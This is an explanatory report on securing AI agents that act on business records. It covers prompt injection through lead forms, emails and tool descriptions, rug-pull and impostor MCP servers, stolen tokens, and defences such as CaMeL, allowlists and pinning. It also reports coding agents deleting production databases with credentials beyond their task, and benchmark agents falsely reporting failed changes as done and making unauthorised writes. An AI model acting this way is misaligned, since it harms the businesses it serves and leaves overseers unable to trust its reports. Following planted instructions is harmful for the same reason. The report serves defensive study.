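In all three Agentforce cases, a stranger's text came in through a lead form and the agent followed it. The changes Salesforce has described restrict what an agent can do afterwards, but don't stop it from obeying the text. They also covered one route at a time. Salesforce added confirmation for email in April, but in June Zenity reported that Slack replies still went out without confirmation.

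The patches made attacks harder. In 2025 an attacker needed $5 and an expired domain, but a year later they had to find errors in how Salesforce's filter read web addresses. If Salesforce's agents had only a few ways to send data out, the company might eventually secure them all. But each new connection can add another, as Slack did, and customers buy agents partly for these connections.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has had similar flaws. In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, in which an email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, later described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak and such flaws as "endemic" to agents that retrieve documents to answer questions. After Microsoft fixed a later Copilot flaw found by Varonis, UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* noted that the patch left the underlying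 design unchanged. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click ways to leak data from Copilot, starting from emails. Simonovich presents this as research by the AI lab of Cato Networks, a security company, though the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a campaign to steal data from victims.

All of these reports come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to look for such flaws and give them memorable names. That affects how alarming the reports sound, but the vendors of the affected software confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

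### Training models to resist, and filtering what they read

Model providers train their models on examples of planted instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. This costs the customer nothing and has made attacks harder. But any remaining failure rate matters, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

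```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each planted lead has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who plants a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who plants five hundred has a chance of more than 99%. Submitting five hundred leads through a public form is as easy as submitting one. This is why Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security.

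Real attempts are not independent, as the results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 show. The attacker was an automated tool that adapts its attempts to the model's responses. It never succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts. But even after 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. In the remaining cases, the model resisted every attempt. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so these numbers are a poor guide to today's rates. They still show that the success rate for single attempts is a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The result also depends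 heavily on what the agent is doing, and none of the tests involved paying invoices or updating a CRM.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that removes anything that looks like an instruction from text before the agent reads it. It would catch a crude attempt in a lead form. It has more trouble with an invoice, where requests are normal, and an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. For this reason, trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that filtering is useful as an early layer but the wrong place for the security boundary.

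Published results for both methods have tended to overstate how well they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against planted instructions and related attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A low attack success rate on a benchmark, such as Progent's on AgentDojo, is therefore strong evidence only if the attackers knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

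### Planning before reading

Another approach accepts that planted text may fool a model and tries to make that harmless. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The second reads the untrusted text and fills in values, but has no tools. For the clerk's payments, the program might look like this:

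```
for email in search_mail(sender="billing@supplier.example"):
    inv = read_fields(email, ["invoice_id", "po_number", "amount"])
    po  = get_purchase_order(inv.po_number)
    if po.supplier == "S-2041" and po.amount == inv.amount:
        schedule_payment("S-2041", inv.invoice_id, inv.amount)
```

Only `read_fields` uses the second model. If an email contains an instruction to forward the supplier list to a stranger, the list isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the model that reads the email can't add one.

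The attacker can still influence the values. An email could give the number of a different open purchase order from the same supplier, and the payment would go through if the amounts matched. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending a value from the CRM to an address taken from an email.

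On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That drop is modest, and would be worth accepting for payments. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the text, but it covers only what the policy forbids. The method also works badly when the steps depend on text the agent has not yet read. Many support tickets amount to "deal with whatever this customer is asking for", which leaves the first model almost nothing to plan in advance.

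Labels are hard to maintain in a system of record. The CRM would have to store who wrote each field and pass that on through the MCP server. A salesperson who copies a visitor's description into an account note would still give a stranger's text an employee's label. If the software instead treated everything near outside text as untrusted, a person would have to approve nearly all of the clerk's invoices by hand.

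### Limiting what leaves

trackr.live puts the security boundary at the outgoing request. There are endless ways to word an instruction, but a browser or server contacts only a limited number of addresses, and a company can list the ones it needs. This control also works when the model has already followed the attacker.

The Salesforce cases show that such a list can fail if nobody removes expired domains, or if the filter reads an address differently from the browser that will fetch it. It can also fail if content loads before the check finishes, as evidently happened when Agentforce reported that it had blocked content that was already being sent. trackr.live describes a similar fault in Copilot, where the leak depended on a race condition while the product was still displaying the answer. Enforcing the list in the company's network as well as in the product would prevent some of these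 failures, but not the Slack leak, because Slack's own servers fetch the preview.

Data can leak without being sent to an outside address. In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker could read stolen data in a field of the support system that was open to customers, so a list of permitted addresses would not have blocked the leak. A company that wants to close off these routes has to include every record an outsider can see, such as ticket replies, supplier portal comments and order notes.

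## Connectors, servers and stored credentials as targets

The software that connects an agent to a record is also a valuable target, though the attacks through lead forms needed no access to it. The finance server in the clerk's example can obtain tokens for everyone who connects through it, so a single break-in could expose the ledgers of many companies. The server also supplies the tool descriptions that the model reads before each payment, and its operator can change those descriptions or the tools' code long after a company has approved the server. Thieves have already stolen the same kind of tokens on a large scale from older integrations, which copy data from one business product to another without an agent.

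### Instructions inside a tool description

The model uses a tool's description to decide when to call the tool and what to put in each input. A server's author can also put unrelated instructions in the description, such as telling the model to include private details from the conversation in every call. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Most hosts send every description to the model at every step, so a poisoned tool can affect a conversation even when nobody calls it, whereas a planted lead works only when an employee asks about it.

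Text in a tool description can also affect calls to other servers, because the host puts every server's descriptions into the same model input. If the clerk has also connected a travel-booking server, text in one of its descriptions could lead the model to enter a different invoice or amount when it calls `schedule_payment`. The finance server's log would contain nothing about the travel server.

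A hostile server can also copy the name of a trusted tool, so that a host that doesn't distinguish tools by server sends it calls and data meant for the trusted one. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, calls this tool-name shadowing. Adding a prefix to each tool name stops the host from confusing the two tools, though the model may still pick the wrong one.

Openly poisoned tool descriptions seem to be rare in public listings. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found none in code from 14,353 servers in MCP's official registry, a public directory where anyone can publish a server. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and could not detect disguised instructions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers, but that category also includes tools that change during a session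 without notice, which can have innocent causes. None of the three flaws that Padilla describes in detail involves a poisoned description.

### Tools that change after approval

A company checks a server before approving it, but the server's tools can change afterward. The client fetches the tool list again whenever its copy expires, and a typical host accepts whatever the server now offers. Researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server works as expected until people trust it and then becomes malicious.

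An update can make an MCP server malicious without changing its tool list. In September 2025, security researchers found that a new version of postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, secretly copied each message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised. The harmful change was a line of code, so a reviewer who read only the tool descriptions would have missed it.

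Kraishan measured how often servers change by comparing successive entries in the official registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having changed silently, but that includes any rewritten description, even a corrected typo. More worrying are the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan accepts, but a client can't use the registry to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool's description changed.

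A server's address can also pass to a new owner without the developer doing anything. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that OX Security, which sells security products, analysed 15,465 servers from three registries. More than 2% of their 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere, and some were available to buy. A buyer could answer calls from any agent still configured to use the old server. Salesforce's expired domain in the ForcedLeak case had the same weakness.

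Approval can fail even when the tool stays the same. OX Security tested the coding agent Claude Code, running on the old Haiku 3.5 model, with a malicious server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a file of the kind that often holds passwords and received it without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that the setting works this way by design and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary.

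### What surveys of MCP servers have found

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines the listings and source code of servers in six marketplaces. This method covers many servers but can't show how companies have configured them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues connected to live servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). This shows the servers' actual settings but leaves out servers inside company networks.

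| Survey | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 servers in six marketplaces, 2025 | Listings and source code | 40.9% updated in the previous 90 days |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | Pattern search of source code, with a sample checked by hand | About 7.6% have a serious weakness |
| OX Security, reported by Muncaster | 15,465 servers in three registries, September 2026 | Registry entries and host names | Nearly 16% of 5,095 host names lead outside the US |
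| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, 2026 | Connection to each server | 40.55% offer their tools without a login |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | Test attacks | 68 reportable flaws |

The 40.55% figure is the most relevant to business records, because anyone who finds one of those 3,233 servers can call its tools. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal CRM server that its owner had mistakenly left without a login. It gave access to more than 5,000 records, with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

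Zhou and colleagues also tested the login process of 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers they had found, and every one had at least one flaw. This sample was unusual because they considered only servers that let clients register themselves, and strict company access controls kept the researchers out of 316 of those. The result may therefore not hold for the best-protected servers.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them require a fixed token or an API key. The tests also left out servers that refused the first connection for lack of a login. In the one scan that counted them, 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential.

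Raw counts from automated scans need even more caution. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% real. For command injection, in which an input makes the server run an attacker's command, only 17% were real. Correcting for these errors reduced the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of 19,000 servers, an AI agent reported 17,558 flaws. A second check removed about 2,500 obvious mistakes, and a different model then reviewed 2,287 of the rest and upheld only 438. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 public vulnerability records and kept 24, partly because "MCP" has other meanings.

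Two of Guo and colleagues' results are hard to use. They say in one place that 11.2% of servers have code that may call sensitive functions, but elsewhere they count 4,095 such servers, or about half. The larger count includes ordinary network requests, which most connectors have to make. They also report that 21.9% of servers had gone more than a year without an update. MCP was less than a year old when the study appeared in September 2025, so either some of these are older projects listed as MCP servers, or the dates are wrong.

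OX Security's finding about foreign host names matters to a company that must keep its data in the United States, but a German company would worry more about the other 84%. In April 2026 OX Security also claimed that a design decision in MCP's official code libraries exposed up to 200,000 installations to attack. The claim concerns local servers, which a host starts by running a command on the user's machine. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and left it to the developers of each affected product to control who can set that command.

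This evidence reveals little about the servers that vendors such as SAP run for their customers. Half the servers in Kraishan's data have at most one star on GitHub, the site's measure of popularity, and a finance department is unlikely to connect its ledger to any of them. But a server from an established vendor can also fail, as Asana's did in 2025.

### Asana's failure to keep customers apart

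Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025 and discovered on June 4 that a bug could show users data from other companies, according to UpGuard (2025). Vendors of online business software usually keep many customers' data in one system and rely on their code to return only the records of the company making the request. Asana's MCP server did not do this reliably, apparently from the day it was released.

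According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers. Asana reported no sign that anyone had viewed another company's information. But it also asked customers to check the data they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently could not rule this out.

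A user could log in correctly, ask an ordinary question and receive a competitor's project plan, even though nobody had stolen a token or planted an instruction. The fault was in Asana's code, so customers could not have prevented this by setting better permissions. Asana kept the server offline until June 17 and reset every connection to it, and each customer had to reconnect manually (SANS's *NewsBites* quotes the notice).

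### Tokens stolen from Drift and Klue

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's website chat product, to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. These companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, so the attackers' requests appeared to come from an approved application and they did not have to break into Salesforce itself. They ran queries for about ten days and searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys that people had typed into support cases. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

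Klue, which supplies sales teams with information about competitors, suffered a similar theft in June 2026. The security company Huntress, one of the victims, said the attackers got in with a still-working credential that Klue had created to test an integration and then abandoned. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the credential led the attackers to OAuth tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and other sales systems. After noticing the theft on June 12, Klue revoked the tokens and removed unauthorized code, and Salesforce disabled its connection to Klue's application.

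Klue found no sign that the attackers had accessed the content its customers store in Klue. The tokens were more valuable because they gave access to the CRMs of many companies. The victims also included Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf, and several of them sell security products. The attackers copied Huntress's contacts, price quotes and sales staff's notes without breaking into any of Huntress's own systems.

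The Drift and Klue thefts did not involve MCP, but an MCP server run by an outside company can hold the same kind of tokens. Those tokens may let a thief do more than take customers' sales data, as in those two thefts. A thief with a payments server's tokens, for example, could try to send money.

### An outside agent in WorkOS's sales tool

WorkOS sells login and access-control software, including for MCP servers. In October 2026 an outside AI agent read customer records through an internal tool that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent belonged to a security researcher who was running benchmark tests and had not meant to involve WorkOS.

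The tool combined data from the company's CRM, customer support and messaging systems. It probably used its own credentials for these systems, since WorkOS had to revoke or replace the credentials of connected services afterwards. If so, the CRM's limits on what each salesperson could see would not have restricted the agent.

WorkOS found four gaps. The tool's API was open to the internet although only staff needed it. It accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended for work on their own machines, similar to the shared secret in ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw. The API also had no rate limit, so the agent could copy records in bulk once it had authenticated. Finally, WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the agent, which first gained access on October 25. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on October 30, after the bulk copying had finished.

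WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), lists phone numbers, account histories, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from customers' Slack conversations among the data involved. An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. WorkOS cites only the researcher's statement as evidence that the data was deleted.

All four gaps are well known in ordinary web software, and a human intruder could have used them too. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls but had not yet moved this one. Companies probably have many half-forgotten tools like it with access to the CRM, and agents that probe for weaknesses automatically make these tools easier to find.

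### Approved servers and pinned definitions

A company can keep its own registry of approved servers and configure its hosts to refuse all others. The registry helps only if someone reviews the servers. OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 public marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses in its code.

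Impostors are a further problem for public registries. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who registers a server under a name such as "github-mcp-server" and records everything users send it. It recommends that registries verify who may use popular names and store a public key for each server so that clients can confirm its identity. These measures don't help if an attacker takes over the genuine server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warns that attackers could add malicious descriptions to legitimate servers by using access tokens that developers have left in public configuration files.

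Pinning detects some later changes. When the company approves a tool, the host computes a fingerprint of its definition and stores it:

```
pin = SHA-256(server address + tool name + description + input schema)
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character gives a different code. The host recalculates the code for each tool's definition whenever it fetches the tool list, and blocks any tool whose code has changed. If the finance server changed the description of `schedule_payment`, the clerk's agent could not use the tool until somebody approved the new text. The server's developer can also sign each definition with a private key, which proves who wrote it but not that it is harmless.

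A pinned definition would not have caught the altered email package, because the harmful change was in the code. If a server runs on the company's own machines, the company can also pin the software package, so that a new version has to pass review before anyone uses it. It can't do this for a remote server, such as a vendor's finance server, so it has to trust the vendor, who can replace the code at any time without the customer seeing it.

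Pinning also creates work for administrators, who may start approving new definitions without reading them if servers change often, as users do with permission prompts. Reviewing every change is probably manageable for a finance department with five tools from one vendor, but not for a company that lets staff connect hundreds of servers. Software can at least compare the old and new definitions automatically. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes detection of changed tool schemas.

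### Testing attested admission

Metere's 2026 proposal would have a host check a signed document before it uses a server at all. The server publishes the document at a fixed web address. A shortened one for the finance server might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "finance.example",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.finance.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "auditor-2026",
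  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The host checks that the signature comes from a key the company trusts, that the key has not expired, and that its owner is allowed to vouch for that clearance level. It then compares the level with the sensitivity of the data and checks that the document covers the server's host name. Even if every check passes, the agent can call only the tools that the company has listed for that server. The host blocks any other call before it reaches the network, regardless of what the server offers or the model requests.

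Metere works for Enclawed, which makes software that includes this check. In the main tests, an AI model generated 27,025 different tool names that were not on the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected all of them. The large number of attempts adds little evidence. The software accepts only exact names, and the model had no private key to sign forgeries, so working code was bound to reject every attempt. A live test with Google's Gmail server confirmed that the tool list works but could not test the signed document, because Google doesn't publish one.

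The check would keep an agent away from an unknown impostor. It would not detect a changed description of an approved tool, because the signed document contains no tool definitions. Metere acknowledges this limit and leaves later changes to separate monitoring software. Among the incidents above, the check would not have helped in the Asana case, where the server was genuine, or against the thefts from Drift and Klue, where the attackers used tokens directly without going through a host.

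The proposal is also vulnerable when a host name lapses. The document is a fixed file, and the server never has to prove that it holds a secret key. Someone who bought the finance server's old host name could publish a saved copy of the document there. The signature would still be valid and the host name would match, so the host would accept the new owner's server until the signer's key expired, if it had an expiry date. Metere lists expiry dates and revocation for individual documents as future work, and the proposal needs both before a company should rely on it for payments.

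The closed list of tools is more useful today, because a company can adopt it without waiting for vendors to sign anything. The other measures have no common standard. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group includes server attestation and changes after approval in its scope. The Agentic AI Foundation has described a system that produces a signed record of each call and the policy decision behind it. Such a record would help an investigator afterwards, but the quality of the decision would still depend on the policy.

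### Shorter-lived tokens and faster revocation

The damage from a stolen token depends on what it permits and how long it works. An access token may last only minutes, but an integration that runs overnight usually also stores a refresh token, which can last for months. A thief who steals the refresh token and the integration's own password can keep obtaining new access tokens. Cutting the life of access tokens from an hour to five minutes therefore achieves little if the integration keeps the refresh token and password in the same place.

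One defence is rotation, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token at each use and cancels the old one. If someone later presents the old token, two parties must hold copies, and the server can cancel the connection. Another defence is to tie the token to a private key that the integration keeps in hardware and cannot export. An intruder inside the integration's systems could still make requests from there but could not use the token anywhere else. Encrypting stored tokens is also sensible, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the program that decrypts them.

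Tokens are safest when nobody stores them. Enterprise-Managed Authorization can work without refresh tokens, but the finance server may still need a stored credential to access the ledger.

To block access tokens that are still valid after a revocation, the finance system would have to check every request with the authorization server, which delays each call. Waiting five minutes for the tokens to expire is acceptable for most reading but may not be for payments, so a finance system could reasonably make the extra check only for requests that change records.

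A company also can't revoke a credential it doesn't know exists. Klue's still worked after the project it was for had ended, and a rule that disables any credential after 90 days without use might have closed that route. Once a company finds a theft, it has to cut off the thief without stopping everyone else's work. Asana's reset disconnected every customer from its MCP server, which was tolerable for a month-old feature but would be much worse for a payroll connection on the last day of the month. If each integration has its own credential, the company can disconnect only the affected ones.

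## Wrong writes, approvals, audit and reversal

An agent can put a wrong entry in the ledger even when no one is attacking it. Suppose the clerk asks it to pay "the Harris invoice" and the finance system has two suppliers called Harris. The agent may pick the wrong one. It may also pay an invoice twice because it never received the reply to its first call, or delete a supplier record that it took for a duplicate. If the clerk has the right to do these things, the finance system accepts the calls.

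### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent of each other:

```
P(no error in 20 steps) = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818
```

About 82% of runs are free of error, so of 10,000 runs about 1,820 contain at least one.

Checks and retries can greatly lower that number. If software catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the agent then gets them right, the error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and only about 200 runs in 10,000 contain an error. Retrying works for a search, which the agent can safely repeat, but not for a payment that has already gone out.

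Errors are also rarely independent. An agent that misreads the request at the first step may get the next 19 wrong as well. In the extreme case, where the steps in a run are either all right or all wrong, only 100 of the 10,000 runs go wrong, but all 20 steps are wrong in each of them.

Errors cluster by task too, as Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) found in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce test of agents on simulated customer records. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds. It passed 78.2% of tasks all three times, compared with the roughly 63% expected if its errors had been independent across rounds. A company can therefore look for the kinds of task an agent gets wrong and leave those to people. Clustering also makes it less useful to run the agent twice and compare answers, because both runs tend to fail on the same tasks.

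### How often agents make the wrong change

In Salesforce's *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), leading agents completed about 58% of business tasks when they got a single request and 35% when they had to hold a conversation. That test mostly graded answers. A newer test by Banerjee and colleagues has 555 tasks in which agents change records, and an agent passes a task only if every check on its actions, its reply and the final records succeeds. The sixteen systems they tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. The two tests are too different for the gap between their scores to measure progress.

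In one run, the agent's reply was fine and its calls passed the checks on action and order, but it had submitted a $15.50 checkout twice. Only the check on the final records caught this, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, 650 runs produced an acceptable reply and still failed the task. On tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents respected it in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Most failures on those tasks were therefore missing or incorrect work rather than forbidden actions.

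An agent can also finish the job and make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted such unauthorised writes for 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In one ambiguous task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails from Alice have that subject. Every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks the model acted without asking.

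The 12.8% figure is somewhat inflated because the ambiguous tasks had no goal that a run could fail to meet, so every run on them counted as meeting the goal. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised write. The models date from early 2026. The best made unauthorised writes in 5.5% of runs and the worst in 25.9%.

Newer models still misreport what they have done. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on simulated versions of Salesforce, Zendesk, Jira and other products. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. The researchers built every task around a temptation or trap, so 40% is not an error rate for ordinary work.

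The largest group, 290 runs, involved false claims. Typically, the software rejected a change and the agent told someone that it had gone through. One task was to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The system rejected the correction, but a model told the clinic that it had updated the record. The models with the fewest violations weren't always useful. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four with the fewest violations, but it did its task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra.

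### Two deleted production databases

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of the course platform DataTalks.Club while moving another website to AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he blames himself for relying too much on his coding agent, Claude Code.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps an inventory of it in a state file. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent then unpacked an archive from the old computer, replaced the current state file with one that listed the production systems, and ran `terraform destroy`.

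The agent had permission to delete everything Terraform managed, and Grigorev let the command run because it sounded reasonable. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform, restores one every night to test it, and runs destructive commands himself.

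In late April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a credential problem while working on a test system. It found a token on the user's machine that gave access to PocketOS's whole account with the hosting company Railway. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although customers who deleted a database through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. PocketOS could no longer see its backups either, but Railway had other copies offsite.

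Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes PocketOS's founder saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the deletion. Both accounts can be true if most of the outage came before the founder and the chief executive spoke. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour undo to its API.

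Both agents had developers' credentials for infrastructure. A clerk's agent that can change the ledger only through `schedule_payment` could not have deleted a database. In each recovery, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the data had survived in a place the agent could not reach.

Kaya and colleagues then tested what determines the damage by having six small models do tasks with hidden hazards on nine database products, with default settings and no prepared backups. The share of runs that permanently lost original records ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, to 11% on Valkey. Restricting permissions as the vendors recommend eliminated this loss on two products but hardly changed it on four others, where the restricted accounts could not drop tables but could still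 delete rows. In a separate test of scripted mistakes on four relational databases, the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered every protected row. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the products would offer the same options for undoing them.

### Preview and validation

The first safeguard is a preview, in which the server works out and displays the effect of a change without committing the change. For INV-881, a preview could show the supplier's full name, the amount, the last digits of the bank account and the ledger entries the payment would create.

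A useful preview must include indirect changes, because one write in a business system often triggers others. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested agents in a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Showing the agents audit logs of the resulting changes raised their success rate by up to seven times. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) recorded these chains of changes by running tool calls in isolated copies of a live platform and reading its audit log. A vendor could produce previews the same way, but would need to keep a realistic copy of the customer's system.

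Next, validation compares the request with the company's existing data. The server can check that INV-881 is still open, that $4,200 matches the purchase order, and that nobody has paid another invoice with the same supplier reference number. If the agent sends only the name "Harris", the server can return both matching suppliers and refuse to pay until it receives a supplier number. The agent might still choose between them without asking the clerk, so the server could also require the clerk to choose.

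### Request keys and transactions

Validation may not stop a duplicate if two copies of a request arrive at almost the same moment, since both can find the invoice open. A unique request key prevents this. The key identifies the payment the clerk intended, and every retry carries the same one. The finance system might store it like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO request_keys (request_key, amount)
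  VALUES ('pay:INV-881:1', 4200);   -- fails if the key already exists
INSERT INTO payments (invoice_id, amount, pay_on)
  VALUES ('INV-881', 4200, '2026-12-11');
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'scheduled'
  WHERE invoice_id = 'INV-881';
COMMIT;
```

The database allows each key only once. When a retry arrives, the first `INSERT` fails, so the server cancels the rest and returns the result of the original payment. If the key matches but the amount differs, the server should return an error, because somebody has changed the request. The final `1` in the key is an instalment number, which lets the clerk pay a second part of the same invoice later.

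It is safer for the server to build the key from the invoice and instalment numbers than to take it from the model or the client. The key gives no protection if the model generates a new one for each attempt, or if the client uses the message's `id`, which changes with every retry.

The database commits the lines between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` as a single transaction, so a crash halfway through can't leave the invoice marked as scheduled without a payment. But the transaction covers only this database, not the bank's transfer or an email to the supplier. The finance system therefore also has to send the bank a unique key of its own and check the transfer's status before it tries again.

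### Whether people read what they approve

Human approval should catch what software can't, such as a valid payment that the clerk never wanted. It works only if the clerk reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

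Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced a routine request with a dangerous command partway through each coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89%. The company was promoting that reviewer, and paid testers have less to lose than people protecting their own systems. Even so, the decline over a session is strong evidence that frequent prompts wear people out.

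Evidence from people outside software is less clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the task. They approved 40% of these extra actions. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. But about a third let it read their bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet. Another 35 people set rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask me". When the assistant asked them about extra actions, they approved 67%.

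A better prompt can help. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like that of an agent that may send an outside auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which in fact contains raw invoice rows. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

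| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the shortest one. A clerk with sixty payments a day would spend about 33 minutes on approvals and would probably start to skim.

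Long-term evidence on skimming is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as reviewers of AI-written code gained experience, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they asked for changes half as often. But they also took longer, and the code may have improved. Some users approve everything automatically, as they had in 80 of 290 reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

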